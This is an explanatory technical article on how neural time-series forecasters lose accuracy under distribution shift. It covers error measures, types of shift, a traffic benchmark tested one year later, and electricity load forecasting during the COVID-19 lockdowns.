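# Why neural time-series forecasters lose accuracy when the data distribution shifts

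## Forecast error, distribution shift and how a drop is measured

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as a city's hourly electricity demand or a patient's blood glucose every five minutes. A neural forecaster is a neural network that estimates the next values of a series from its recent values. These networks now forecast traffic, power demand, glucose and weather, and they often have lower error than older statistical methods on test data that resemble their training data. Much of that advantage can disappear when the year, the population or the operating conditions change. A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produces the data a model is used on.

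Forecast error rises when a model no longer fits the process it forecasts, and also when the process becomes harder for any model to predict. Comparing error before and after a shift does not separate these two causes.

### From context window to horizon

Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, write a neural forecaster as a function f with parameters θ that maps L past values to H future ones:

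fθ : ℝᴸ → ℝᴴ

The L past values are the context window and the H future values are the horizon. Traffic studies commonly use a horizon of twelve readings, which is one hour when sensors report every five minutes. Developers train the network by cutting long series into many pairs of context and horizon and adjusting θ until the forecasts are close to the actual values. Some networks take in many series at once, or add calendar and weather data, and some output a distribution of possible values instead of a single number. θ is fixed after training, so the network applies the same mapping to every context window, whether it comes from the training year or from five years later.

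Pretrained forecasters are a newer class of model, each trained on a large collection of series from many fields and then applied to new ones. In zero-shot use, they forecast a series without training on it. Shift is harder to define for these models because their training data are a huge mixture that developers do not always disclose.

Researchers usually test a forecaster on a single chronological split of the data. In *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the common 6:2:2 ratio. They train the model on the first 60% of the period, choose settings on the next 20% and test on the last 20%. With a calendar year of data, the test begins on 20 October. With two summer months of Californian traffic, it covers only the last thirteen days of August. Wang and colleagues object that researchers using conventional traffic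 datasets test a model just a few weeks after training, on the same roads and with much the same travel habits. This is in effect an in-distribution test, meaning that the held-out data come from the same period, population or conditions as the training data.

*DBCM* (2026), which proposes a method for adapting forecasters during use, describes the shifts in standard benchmark test splits as often mild. In *Seeking SOTA* (2026), Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues argue that most benchmarks consist of series with strong, persistent cycles, and that this obscures real progress. A model can score well on such series by reproducing their daily and weekly cycles, so a good score is weak evidence that the model will stay accurate when those cycles change.

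### Error measures

For one window, let y₁ to y_H be the actual values and ŷ₁ to ŷ_H the forecasts. The three most common measures are the mean absolute error, the mean squared error and its square root:

MAE = (1/H) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

MSE = (1/H) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

RMSE = √MSE

Lower is better for both mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE), but MSE gives more weight to large errors. Four errors of 2 give an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 also give an MAE of 2, but an MSE of 7. A shift that causes large errors in only a few hours therefore affects MSE much more strongly than MAE.

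The measured error also depends on how researchers combine errors across windows. *GlucoBench* (Sergazinov, Chun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for glucose forecasting, reports the median error over windows because a few windows have very large errors. The median is a sensible summary of typical forecast error, but it gives little weight to the rare windows on which a forecaster fails badly.

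Errors in kilowatts and errors in cars per hour do not compare directly. The mean absolute scaled error divides a model's MAE by the historical error of a naive forecast that repeats the last season. Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, give it in this form, for a history of T values and a season of m steps:

MASE = MAE ÷ [ (1/(T − m)) Σ |y(t) − y(t−m)| ], summed over t = m+1, …, T

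With hourly data and a daily cycle, m is 24. A MASE below 1 means the model's errors are smaller on average than the naive forecast's errors on the historical data. Because the denominator is computed from that history, the MASE of every method, including the naive forecast, roughly doubles if the series becomes twice as volatile afterward.

For a forecast that is a distribution, the standard measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Garza and colleagues estimate it from nine quantiles, the values that the outcome should fall below 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the time. Each quantile forecast q̂(τ) incurs a penalty ρ, the pinball loss, that depends on u = y − q̂(τ). The penalty is τu if the outcome lies above the quantile and (1 − τ)|u| if it lies below. Take a 90% quantile forecast of 10. An outcome of 12 costs 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while an outcome of 8 costs only 0.1 × 2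 = 0.2, because outcomes below the 90% quantile are what the forecast implies nine times in ten. The score adds up these penalties:

CRPS ≈ (1/H) Σᵢ (2/9) Σ ρ(yᵢ − q̂ᵢ(τ)), with the inner sum over τ = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9

If all nine quantiles coincide, the formula reduces to the MAE. A model lowers its CRPS by getting both the location and width of its distribution right, so the score can reveal overconfidence after a shift even when the model's central forecasts remain good.

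None of these measures suits every system. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) point out that even a perfect model of such a system soon has a large MSE, so they compare the long-run behavior of the model and the system instead.

### Degradation

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data from a period, population or conditions that differ from those of training. Degradation is the relative rise in error from the in-distribution test to the OOD test:

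degradation = (OOD error ÷ in-distribution error) − 1

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, use this formula with MAE to study pretrained forecasters on road traffic. A result of 0.29 means that error rose by 29%, and a negative result means that it fell. When the test data moved from peak to off-peak hours, the error of the two models they examined fell by between 28% and 55%, because quiet roads are easier to forecast.

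The measured drop in accuracy depends heavily on the error measure. If every error doubles, MAE rises by 100% and MSE by 300%, so percentages from studies that use different measures are not directly comparable. A model can even improve on one measure and worsen on another. Chronos-2, one of the models in the study by Bishi and colleagues, improved by 34% in MAE on off-peak traffic in San Diego but worsened by 63% in relative error, because the traffic flows were much smaller.

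A ratio also inflates when its denominator is small. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, corrupted the inputs of 21 forecasters and compared errors before and after. MSE rose by similar amounts for N-BEATS and FEDformer, 21.1 and 23.2 respectively. But the ratio of corrupted to clean error was about 55 for N-BEATS and 23 for FEDformer, mainly because N-BEATS had less than half the clean error. A model can therefore look more fragile just because it was more accurate on clean inputs. To address this, the paper reports the absolute rise alongside the ratio.

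### What can shift

Let x stand for the context window and y for the horizon. Their joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), where P(x) describes how often each recent history occurs and P(y|x) describes how likely each future is given that history.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a heat wave can push temperatures above any in the training data while the physics of the atmosphere stays the same. Covariate shift does harm only where the network has learned P(y|x) incorrectly. This can happen outside the range of the training data, where training does not constrain the network and its output may be far off. Berthelier and colleagues distinguish two kinds of input change: over time, as when a city's electricity consumption grows, and across series, as when a model moves from one solar plant to another of a different size.

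Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same recent history leads to a different future. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) calls this concept shift. Research on data streams often uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution. When P(y|x) changes, the mapping the network learned becomes out of date, however accurate it was on the old data.

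Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends on what x contains. Suppose a week of normal demand precedes a lockdown. If the model receives only past demand, an ordinary history is now followed by unusual demand, which is concept drift. If x also included a lockdown variable, the relation between x and y might be stable, and the problem would be a value of x that never occurred in training.

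Forecasting adds another kind of shift, between the context window and the horizon. In *Dish-TS*, Fan, Wang and colleagues define it as a distance between the distributions of values in the two windows that exceeds a small threshold. They distinguish it from the drift of context windows over time, which is what earlier forecasting work usually meant by distribution shift. Even in a series whose rules never change, a context that ends on Friday night and a horizon that covers Saturday can have quite different averages every week. The shift does harm when a method assumes that both windows share a mean and a spread. Fan and colleagues say that instance normalization makes this assumption. It subtracts each context window's mean and divides by its standard deviation before forecasting, then reverses both steps on the output.

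### A worked example

A series with one simple rule is enough to show why degradation alone is hard to interpret. Suppose that

y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t) + ε,

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a model has learned the rule exactly, so that it forecasts 0.9 y(t). Its error at every step is the noise itself. The MSE is 1 and no model can do better. The series wanders around 0 with a variance of 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26. Now leave the model as it is and change the process in one of three ways.

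(a) The noise variance rises from 1 to 4. The model's error is still just the noise, so the MSE also rises to 4, a degradation of 300%. The model's forecast, 0.9 y(t), is still the best possible one.

(b) The long-run mean moves from 0 to 10. The rule becomes y(t+1) = 10 + 0.9 (y(t) − 10) + ε, which simplifies to 1 + 0.9 y(t) + ε. The forecasts are too low by 1 on average, so the MSE is the squared bias plus the noise variance, 1² + 1 = 2. A model retrained on the new data would add the missing 1 and return to an MSE of 1.

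(c) The coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The model's error becomes −0.4 y(t) + ε. The series now has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.5²) = 1.33, so the MSE is 0.16 × 1.33 + 1, or about 1.21. A retrained model would again reach an MSE of 1.

Measured by degradation, the noisier period is much the worst of the three, but it is the only one in which the model needs no correction. Comparing the model with one retrained on the new data also helps, as does calculating its skill, which is its error relative to that of a simple reference forecast on the same data. Skill is written here as 1 − (model's MSE ÷ reference MSE), so it is 0 when the model only matches the reference and negative when it does worse. The table uses two references, a forecast that repeats the last value and one that always predicts the old mean, which is 0.

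| Period | Model's MSE | Degradation | MSE after retraining | Skill against last value | Skill against old mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Noise variance 4 | 4.00 | +300% | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Long-run mean 10 | 2.00 | +100% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.98 |
| Coefficient 0.5 | 1.21 | +21% | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the noisier period both skill scores stay the same, as they should. After the mean has moved, repeating the last value beats the model by a wide margin, because the last value already contains the new level. Skill against the old mean rises from 0.81 to 0.98, but only because the old mean has become a very poor forecast. With the weaker coefficient, skill against the last value rises slightly and skill against the old mean falls sharply. Part of this drop occurs because the series has become less predictable, and even a perfect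 model would reach only 0.25. Comparing a model with a baseline therefore catches some failures and misses others. Comparing it with a retrained model is cleaner. The old model's error equals the retrained model's in the noisier period, and is 2 times as large after the change of mean and 1.21 times as large after the change of coefficient.

The conclusion about the noisier period holds only for single-number forecasts. If the model also outputs a distribution, with the variance of 1 that was right in training, its 80% intervals now contain the outcome only about 48% of the time. Its CRPS is 1.22, compared with 1.13 for a forecast with the correct width. P(y|x) has changed in its spread but not its center, so a probabilistic forecaster has to relearn the spread.

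A pure covariate shift would not make this model less accurate. If one large shock pushed the series up to 50 and it then followed the old rule back down, the forecast 0.9 y(t) would be as accurate as before. A neural network fitted to the same data might not be, because nearly all of its training inputs would lie between −7 and 7. The two kinds of shift also interact. The weaker coefficient raises the MSE by only 0.21 because the series now stays close to 0. If the inputs had kept their old spread, the same error in the model's coefficient would have raised it by 0.84.

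### A harder period or a model that has become wrong

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, make this ambiguity their main complaint about existing tests. The gap between in-distribution and OOD results, they argue, combines a model's failure to adapt with data that have become harder in themselves. Their remedy is to divide the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at an earlier time t by the accuracy of a model trained at τ:

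g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) ÷ A(τ, τ)

Iovine and colleagues cap the value at 1. For forecast errors, where lower is better, the corresponding ratio is the old model's error divided by the retrained model's error, both measured on the same new data, as computed above. They tested their measures on school portraits and satellite images, not on forecasts, but the argument doesn't depend on images. The practical obstacle is a lack of new data. Two weeks into a lockdown there is little to retrain on, and for a record-breaking storm there may be nothing. A retrained network is also only an estimate of the best possible model, and a poor one if the new sample is small.

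*Severe but Harmless* reports two cases that look similar when a model's error is compared only with its own error on other data, but different when a simple historical average is the reference. On a group of Los Angeles road sensors, the error of two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, was 19% and 21% higher than on the other sensors. The historical average lost even more accuracy there, so those roads are probably just harder to forecast. On San Diego weekends, error was 29% higher than on weekdays for Chronos-2 and 8% higher for TimesFM, but the historical average became more accurate. Its MAE was 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes on weekends, against 27.9 over the whole test period, while Chronos-2 had a weekend MAE of 26.1. Chronos-2 therefore lost accuracy on weekends even though they were easier to forecast. The evidence is weaker for TimesFM, whose rise could be chance when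 Bishi and colleagues resample the calendar days.

Retraining results support the same conclusion. Bishi and colleagues also trained Graph WaveNet, a network designed for road sensors, on weekdays alone, and its weekend MAE was 24.7. When they trained the same architecture on weekends alone, its weekend MAE was 15.6. Weekend traffic in San Diego is therefore quite predictable for a network whose training data includes weekends.

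Low degradation can also mislead, since even a forecast that always returns the same constant would look stable. *TimeSynth* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear forecasters on artificial oscillating signals whose properties move away from the training range. The linear models looked stable, but their errors in timing the oscillation were already high before any shift and stayed high.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a change in loss more finely, using examples from tabular and image data. It separates three causes: a larger share of hard examples that were already common in training, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and examples that were rare or absent in training. This helps in deciding whether to collect more data or fit a new relation. The comparison with a retrained model is still needed, because in the worked example this method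 would attribute the whole rise in loss in the noisier period to a changed relation, although no point forecast could have avoided it.

### How researchers construct a shift

Tests of forecasters under shift follow a handful of designs, and the design largely decides which explanations of a drop remain open.

- Same calendar dates in the next year. Wang and colleagues train on one year and test on the same late-autumn or summer dates of that year and of a later one, which holds the season constant but lets everything else vary, including, for several of their datasets, the arrival of COVID-19.
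- Held-out subjects. Sergazinov and colleagues set aside 10% of patients entirely as the OOD test and use later readings from the other 90% as the in-distribution test.
- Held-out regimes. A regime is a recurring operating condition such as weekends, and researchers either train without it or score it separately. Göring and colleagues apply the idea to physical systems, with training data from some basins of attraction (sets of starting states that lead to the same long-run behavior) and tests in others.
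- Events removed from training. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, delete strong cyclones from a weather model's training data and test it on the strongest ones. A control model, from whose data they delete the same number of samples at random while keeping the strong cyclones, forecasts those storms about as well as the model with full data, which rules out the smaller volume of data as the cause.
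- Synthetic changes. Zhao and colleagues corrupt the context window and leave the horizon untouched, so each forecast has a clean twin with the same correct answer and the future is no harder to predict in itself. The price is that the corruption is the experimenters' own invention, and its severity may not match what real sensors do.
- Live scoring. Garza and colleagues collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, which excludes leakage, the presence of test data in training or model selection. As *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) notes, newer data also differ from older data for reasons unrelated to leakage, so a lower score on live data does not by itself show that the earlier scores were inflated.

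## City traffic and travel-demand models tested a year later

The ST-OOD (spatiotemporal out-of-distribution) benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests networks on six kinds of city data. Most of the leading networks lost a lot of accuracy when they forecast the same dates one year later. On Californian traffic, nearly all of the loss came from the parts of a network that treat each sensor differently. This does not clearly show that the city itself had changed, because a mix-up in the order of the sensors would have produced much the same numbers.

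### The six datasets

Four of the datasets are hourly: bike hires at 609 stations in Chicago, taxi pickups in 77 Chicago community areas, non-emergency requests to New York's 311 city-services line in 71 districts, and pedestrian counts at 99 points in Zurich. The other two have a reading every five minutes: vehicle speeds at 139 places in New York and traffic flow at 170 detectors in Riverside and San Bernardino Counties, California. Wang and colleagues ran 13 models with two random seeds each and averaged the error over the next twelve readings.

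Wang and colleagues' description of their data contains errors. In the text, the bike data cover 585 stations in 2013 and 2014, but in the summary table they cover 609 stations in 2019 and 2020. The test years for Californian traffic are 2017 and 2018 in the table but 2016 and 2017 in the text. The text must be right if the models were trained on 2016 data and also tested on data from the same year. The paper also reports that the average rise in RMSE ranges from 40.06% for New York speeds to 116.44% for Californian flow. In its results table, however, 40.06% is the rise for 311 requests, and New York speeds have the smallest rise, 20.60%.

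### Graphs and node embeddings

The simplest way to forecast readings from 170 detectors is to treat them as separate series and apply the same weights to each. Two of the benchmark's models, LSTM and WaveNet, do this. LSTM is a recurrent network that reads each series step by step, and WaveNet slides learned filters along the series.

A graph network also uses readings from related sensors. Its developer describes the road network with an adjacency matrix A, which has one row and one column per sensor. The entry for two sensors is 1 if they are connected and 0 if they are not. In ST-OOD, two sensors are connected if they are within 500 meters of each other, and two 311 districts if they adjoin. In its simplest form, one layer of the network computes

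H′ = σ(A H W)

where H holds a row of features for each sensor, W holds learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Multiplying by A adds up the features of each sensor's neighbors, so a queue at one detector can change the forecast for the next one. STGCN is an early network of this kind.

Sensors that are close together do not always behave alike, and distant ones sometimes do. Graph WaveNet therefore combines the road graph with an adaptive adjacency matrix, which it learns from the data:

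A_adaptive = softmax(ReLU(E₁E₂ᵀ))

Each sensor has one learned vector in E₁ and another in E₂. If the dot product of two sensors' vectors is large, the network links them strongly, however far apart they are. ReLU replaces negative products with zero, and softmax scales each row to sum to 1.

STID (Spatial-Temporal Identity) uses a learned vector for each sensor, called a node embedding, but no graph. It joins a sensor's recent readings to that sensor's vector and to vectors for the time, and passes them all through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers. Suppose two detectors have counted the same number of cars over the past hour, but one is beside a school and the other is on a residential street. Their next hour may be quite different, and the node embeddings let STID forecast them differently. But the vectors are fixed after training, so if the school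 closes, which is a case of concept drift, STID will keep forecasting the afternoon school traffic.

### Californian traffic in 2016 and 2017

Wang and colleagues also tested STID without its node embeddings, a model they call MLP. The table compares it with eight other models on Californian traffic flow. The errors are mean absolute errors (MAE) in vehicles per five minutes.

| Model | How it distinguishes sensors | 2016 | 2017 | Degradation |
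|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | It does not | 16.07 | 16.23 | +1% |
| WaveNet | It does not | 16.39 | 16.73 | +2% |
| LSTM | It does not | 16.47 | 16.84 | +2% |
| Graph WaveNet | Road graph and adaptive graph | 14.66 | 25.41 | +73% |
| STAEformer | Learned embeddings with attention | 13.52 | 31.39 | +132% |
| STID | Node embeddings | 14.27 | 36.76 | +158% |
| MTGNN | Learned graph | 15.12 | 45.97 | +204% |
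| AGCRN | Node embeddings and learned graph | 15.23 | 48.53 | +219% |
| STGCN | Road graph | 15.76 | 69.17 | +339% |

The comparison between STID and MLP is the most informative in the benchmark because the models differ only in STID's node embeddings. STID's error rises from 14.27 in 2016 to 36.76 in 2017, while the MLP's barely changes. The MLP's steady error shows that August 2017 was no harder to forecast than August 2016, at least for a model that treats all sensors alike. STID's loss of accuracy therefore comes from its node embeddings, which had become wrong or had ended up attached to the wrong sensors. The embeddings were useful in 2016, when removing them raised the error by 13%.

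WaveNet and Graph WaveNet are a less closely matched pair. They use similar filters over time, but only Graph WaveNet uses a graph. Its error is lower than WaveNet's in 2016 but about 50% higher in 2017.

Node embeddings cannot be the whole explanation, because STGCN relies on the road graph and did worst. Wang and colleagues argue that real road graphs make networks more robust than purely learned graphs do, citing Graph WaveNet and STGODE, which also uses a road graph. But STGODE's error in 2017 was 37.39, slightly worse than STID's. A better summary is that every component tied to individual sensors did harm in 2017, whether the network had learned it or its developers had supplied it.

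### Model rankings in the later year

In California, the three models with the highest errors in 2016 had the lowest errors in 2017. A developer who chose a model by its same-year score would have picked STAEformer, whose 2017 error was almost twice the MLP's. Rankings across all six datasets changed in the same direction. D²STGNN, a network with both fixed and changing graphs, had the best average MAE rank in the same-year test (2.50) but was seventh in the later year (6.83). The MLP was eleventh or lower on every dataset in the same-year test but second overall in the later year, with an average rank of 4.33.

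The abstract of the paper states that most models do worse than a simple MLP under shift. By MAE, this is true on four datasets:

- In California and Zurich, all twelve other models had higher errors than the MLP.
- On New York speeds, eleven did, and WaveNet tied with it.
- On Chicago bikes, ten did, but several were within a few percent.
- On 311 requests, ten of the twelve beat the MLP, though by 4% at most.
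- On Chicago taxis, the MLP's average rank implies that it came somewhere between eighth and tenth.

STID had the best average rank in the later year, 3.67 by MAE and 3.00 by RMSE. But average ranks don't show the size of the errors. STID's MAE ranked sixth in California, where it was more than double the MLP's, and fifth on New York speeds. A city that needed one model for many purposes might still choose STID, but it would be a poor choice for traffic control in Riverside, California.

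The next table shows how the usefulness of node embeddings varies by dataset. Each cell gives the same-year MAE followed by the later-year MAE. STONE, in the last column, is a method built for shifted traffic data.

| Dataset | Later year | STID | STID without node embeddings | STONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 311 requests, New York | 2020 | 2.09 → 2.61 | 2.19 → 2.69 | 2.15 → 2.20 |
| Taxi pickups, Chicago | 2014 | 13.73 → 19.74 | 16.47 → 22.22 | 17.37 → 17.62 |
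| Bike hires, Chicago | 2020 | 1.30 → 1.91 | 1.37 → 1.92 | 1.34 → 3.06 |
| Pedestrians, Zurich | 2020 | 27.85 → 38.54 | 33.36 → 36.39 | 30.76 → 49.22 |
| Vehicle speed, New York | 2020 | 4.65 → 6.19 | 5.26 → 4.47 | 5.21 → 5.65 |
| Traffic flow, California | 2017 | 14.27 → 36.76 | 16.07 → 16.23 | 17.84 → 17.85 |

In the later year, removing the embeddings improved accuracy a lot in California and on New York speeds. In Zurich it lowered MAE a little, but STID's RMSE was still better with embeddings (61.02) than without them (63.10). Removing them made almost no difference for bikes and reduced accuracy for taxis and 311 requests.

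Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the kind of shift. They compared the same days in different years using two measures. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, shows whether the relation between neighboring sensors stays the same. Dynamic time warping measures how far apart two curves are after stretching them in time for the best match. By these measures, the taxi and 311-request data had changed mainly over time, and the other four datasets mainly in space. Embeddings should do harm when relations between places change, and they did on all of those four datasets except the bike data.

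### Dropout on the embeddings

If a network depends too much on its node embeddings, weakening them during training should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers in each embedding to zero at every training step so that the network cannot rely fully on any of them. They tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05 on STID and Graph WaveNet.

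On Californian flow, moderate dropout cut STID's 2017 RMSE from 54 to 24 but raised its 2016 RMSE by about 3 points. Without embeddings, the model's 2017 RMSE was 27.81, so the embeddings still held some useful information that year. On New York speeds, dropout lowered the later-year RMSE by about 1 point and barely changed the same-year result. Dropout also helped Graph WaveNet, and in California it did so with almost no increase in 2016 error.

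This supports the diagnosis, and dropout is an easy remedy to apply. But the rate is hard to choose, because dropout slightly raises the error on data from the training year. A developer who tunes the model on held-out data from that year will therefore tend to set the rate too low.

### Methods built for shifted traffic data

CaST, CauSTG and STONE are designed to find relations that stay the same across different conditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods gain stability mainly by underfitting, so they fit even the training year poorly. In California, STONE's error barely changed, from 17.84 in 2016 to 17.85 in 2017, but the MLP was more accurate in both years. CaST's error fell from 23.73 to 22.52, and it was much less accurate than STID in 2016 but much more accurate in 2017. None of the three methods was stable in Zurich or on the Chicago bike data.

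In the later year, STONE had a lower MAE than STID on four of the six datasets in Wang and colleagues' table. Their statement that STID beat these methods on most tasks therefore does not hold for STONE in that year. STONE also beat the MLP by a wide margin on taxis and 311 requests.

These figures are unusually regular. Across all six datasets, CauSTG's MAE and RMSE are 1.10 times CaST's, and STONE's are 0.75 times CaST's in the training year and 0.79 times in the later year. The other models' results show no such pattern. Separately trained networks would not normally produce constant ratios on data as different as bike hires and road speeds. Whatever the reason, the table is weak evidence both for the claim of underfitting and for STONE's good results.

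In a companion paper on road traffic alone, *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, the same team (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy. They divide the day into periods so that relations between sensors differ most from one period to another, learn one graph generator for each period, and mix the generators according to the current readings. With this addition, Graph WaveNet's error on the Californian detectors in 2017 fell from 34.86 to 17.14. But the plain LSTM in ST-OOD, which has no graph, had an error of 16.84 on those detectors, so the addition only brought Graph WaveNet about level with it. On the PEMS04 detectors, from the San Francisco Bay Area, Graph WaveNet with the addition still had a higher error than the LSTM (26.01 against 24.26).

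The companion paper's largest reported improvement, 56.72% for STAEformer, depends on an RMSE of 23.29 reported alongside an MAE of 24.16. These two figures cannot both be correct, because RMSE is never smaller than MAE on the same errors.

### The pandemic and three later years in New York

The later year is 2020 in four of the six datasets, if the table gives the right year for the bike data. Those tests therefore measure the effect of COVID-19 as much as ordinary change in a city. Wang and colleagues cite a 28% fall in New York's 311 requests that year, and they attribute the changed relations between places in Zurich to remote work. The pandemic cannot explain the California result, which is the largest, or the taxi result, because the later year in both datasets was well before 2020.

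Architecture made almost no difference on 311 requests, where every model's later-year MAE was between 2.60 and 2.70, whether or not it used a graph. ST-OOD has no models retrained on the later year, so it cannot show whether 2020 was harder to forecast or all 13 models had become outdated in the same way.

New York speeds are more informative, because the companion paper follows them for three years. The models trained on spring 2019 and had these MAEs:

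| Model | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.19 | 4.50 | 6.07 | 5.54 |
| Graph WaveNet | 4.77 | 6.79 | 7.41 | 5.99 |
| STAEformer | 4.70 | 6.15 | 7.16 | 6.02 |
| MTGNN | 4.72 | 6.54 | 8.15 | 6.67 |

The LSTM's error fell by 13% in 2020, so speeds were easier to forecast that spring, presumably because lockdown had thinned the traffic. Graph WaveNet's error rose by 42% on the same data. Its raw error was highest in 2021, but the LSTM also did worse that year, so the graph doesn't account for all of the rise. Graph WaveNet's error was 0.92 times the LSTM's in 2019, 1.51 times in 2020, 1.22 times in 2021 and 1.08 times in 2022. The graph's disadvantage was therefore greatest during the lockdown and then shrank, which looks like a temporary disruption rather than a steady decline as the model aged.

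### Whether the sensors line up between years

A data file identifies each sensor by its column position. If the twelfth column belongs to different detectors in the 2016 and 2017 files, STID attaches the wrong vector to the readings and a graph network combines readings from the wrong neighbors. The MLP, LSTM and WaveNet apply the same weights to every column, so changing the column order would not change their average error. The Californian results match this pattern.

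The ST-OOD paper describes no procedure for matching sensors between years, though in the companion paper Wang and colleagues state that the sensors are identical. This is harder to check for some datasets than for others. All the Californian data come from the state's Performance Measurement System (PeMS), which numbers every station, but the benchmark files do not always keep those numbers. *DeCo* (2026), which adds speed and occupancy readings to the standard datasets, relies on a published station list for PEMS03. The sensors in PEMS07 are anonymous, so *DeCo* identifies each one by comparing 98 days of flow with the PeMS records.

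In the companion paper, Graph WaveNet's error rose by 12% a year later on PEMS03, which has a station list, but by 67% on PEMS07, which has none, and by 140% on PEMS08, which ST-OOD also uses. Similarly, among the six ST-OOD datasets, node embeddings were still clearly useful in the later year only for taxi pickups and 311 requests, which belong to fixed administrative areas that are hard to confuse.

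The size of the Californian loss is also suspicious. In *VaryST*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) moved models between Californian road networks without retraining them. STD-PLM, a forecaster built on a pretrained language model, had an MAE between 22.86 and 26.64 on PEMS08 after training on different roads. STID's error was 36.76 after training on what should have been the same roads one year earlier. The test years differ, but it would be odd if a road network differed more from itself a year earlier than from a network in another region.

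Other evidence suggests a real change. Wang and colleagues found little change in the shape of daily traffic curves between years, including on PEMS04, where graph networks lost much of their accuracy. If they compared each column with the same column in the other year, a scrambled order should have produced a large difference. In New York the graph networks' disadvantage shrank by 2022, whereas a fixed error in sensor order would have continued to reduce their accuracy. A mismatch is therefore possible for the Californian data but less likely for New York. Matching the 2016 and 2017 columns of PEMS08 to PeMS station numbers, as *DeCo* did for PEMS07, would show whether the sensors match.

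In either case, the ablation shows that the node embeddings caused STID's loss of accuracy. The matching determines whether the result is also evidence of how fast cities change.

### Later tests with known stations

Newer studies use data that track stations from year to year. Guo and colleagues trained three models on summer 2011 data from PeMS District 3, in northern California, and tested them on each summer up to 2017. After one year, MAE had risen 13% for STD-PLM but fallen 6% for VaryST and 4% for STOP. After six years, it had risen 32% for STD-PLM, 8% for VaryST and 18% for STOP. These increases are far smaller than those in ST-OOD. District 3 may be unusually stable, since PEMS03 also comes from there. In addition, STOP and VaryST are both designed to handle shifts.

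VaryST computes a description of each sensor from the past week of readings instead of using node embeddings, so the description changes when the traffic does. This keeps most of the benefit of telling sensors apart. On the standard same-period test for PEMS08, its MAE was 12.89, compared with 13.42 for a version of STID with the same week of history. When Guo and colleagues trained VaryST on PEMS04 and applied it to PEMS08, the error was only 8% higher than after training on PEMS08. The trade-off between same-year accuracy and stability in ST-OOD therefore applies to networks that store learned information about each sensor in fixed weights, not to all networks.

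*From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* (Yin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes the retrained models that ST-OOD lacks. The study follows nine Californian districts by station number for up to 27 years, using 31 days from each year. In the Bay Area district, a graph network trained only on 2002 had an average MAE of 42.1 over the years to 2025. Retraining the network every year reduced this to 22.1, while repeating the last reading gave 27.7. The outdated network was thus much less accurate than repeating the last reading, although later data were still quite predictable. The network also has to forecast stations that did not exist in 2002, and it could not have learned vectors for them, so a forecaster can become outdated even without node embeddings.

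The comparison exaggerates the effect of age, because the first year's data were poor. Only 16% of the possible test readings in the Bay Area were valid in 2002. In another district, where the figures were 27.4 and 11.9, the first year had only six stations. The average also covers gaps of up to 23 years, so it is weak evidence about a one-year-old model.

Yin and colleagues also compared ways of keeping a model current. In every district, continuing to train last year's network on this year's data gave an MAE 0.32 to 0.73 lower than training a new one. *Learning with Calibration* (2025) proposes a lighter method, ST-TTC, which corrects a trained model's forecasts as the true values arrive. Yin and colleagues applied it to networks they had already retrained that year, and it lowered the average error by only 0.02 to 0.16. That test does not show how much ST-TTC would help a network that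 has not been retrained, where a correction would matter most.

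## Electricity demand forecasts during the COVID-19 lockdowns

The lockdowns of spring 2020 changed electricity demand within days, on known dates and for a known reason, so they are a cleaner test of forecasters than city traffic a year later, where mixed-up sensors may explain part of the loss. Day-ahead errors nearly tripled in New York City and more than tripled in France. Non-neural models lost about as much accuracy as neural networks. Researchers removed much of the extra error by continually updating the models or giving them data on how much people were moving around. Most of these studies date from 2020 to 2023 and tested small networks, so the results may not apply to pretrained forecasters.

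### Why a lockdown disrupts a load model

Models that forecast electricity demand, or "load", usually take the weather, the calendar and past load as inputs (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020, *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*). Weather determines how much heating and cooling people need. The calendar inputs, such as the hour and the day of the week, stand in for whether offices, schools and shops are open, which the model has no direct data on. In a lockdown, the calendar inputs for a Tuesday stay the same even though most of the city is at home.

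Boston's electricity load had two pronounced peaks on 20 March 2019. On the same date in 2020, early in the pandemic, it was nearly flat, with a small peak in the early evening. Both days were weekdays with similar weather. According to *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025), a grid operator can expect the effect of temperature on load to hold steady in a lockdown while the weekly pattern changes strongly. Weekday load should rise in residential areas and fall in commercial districts.

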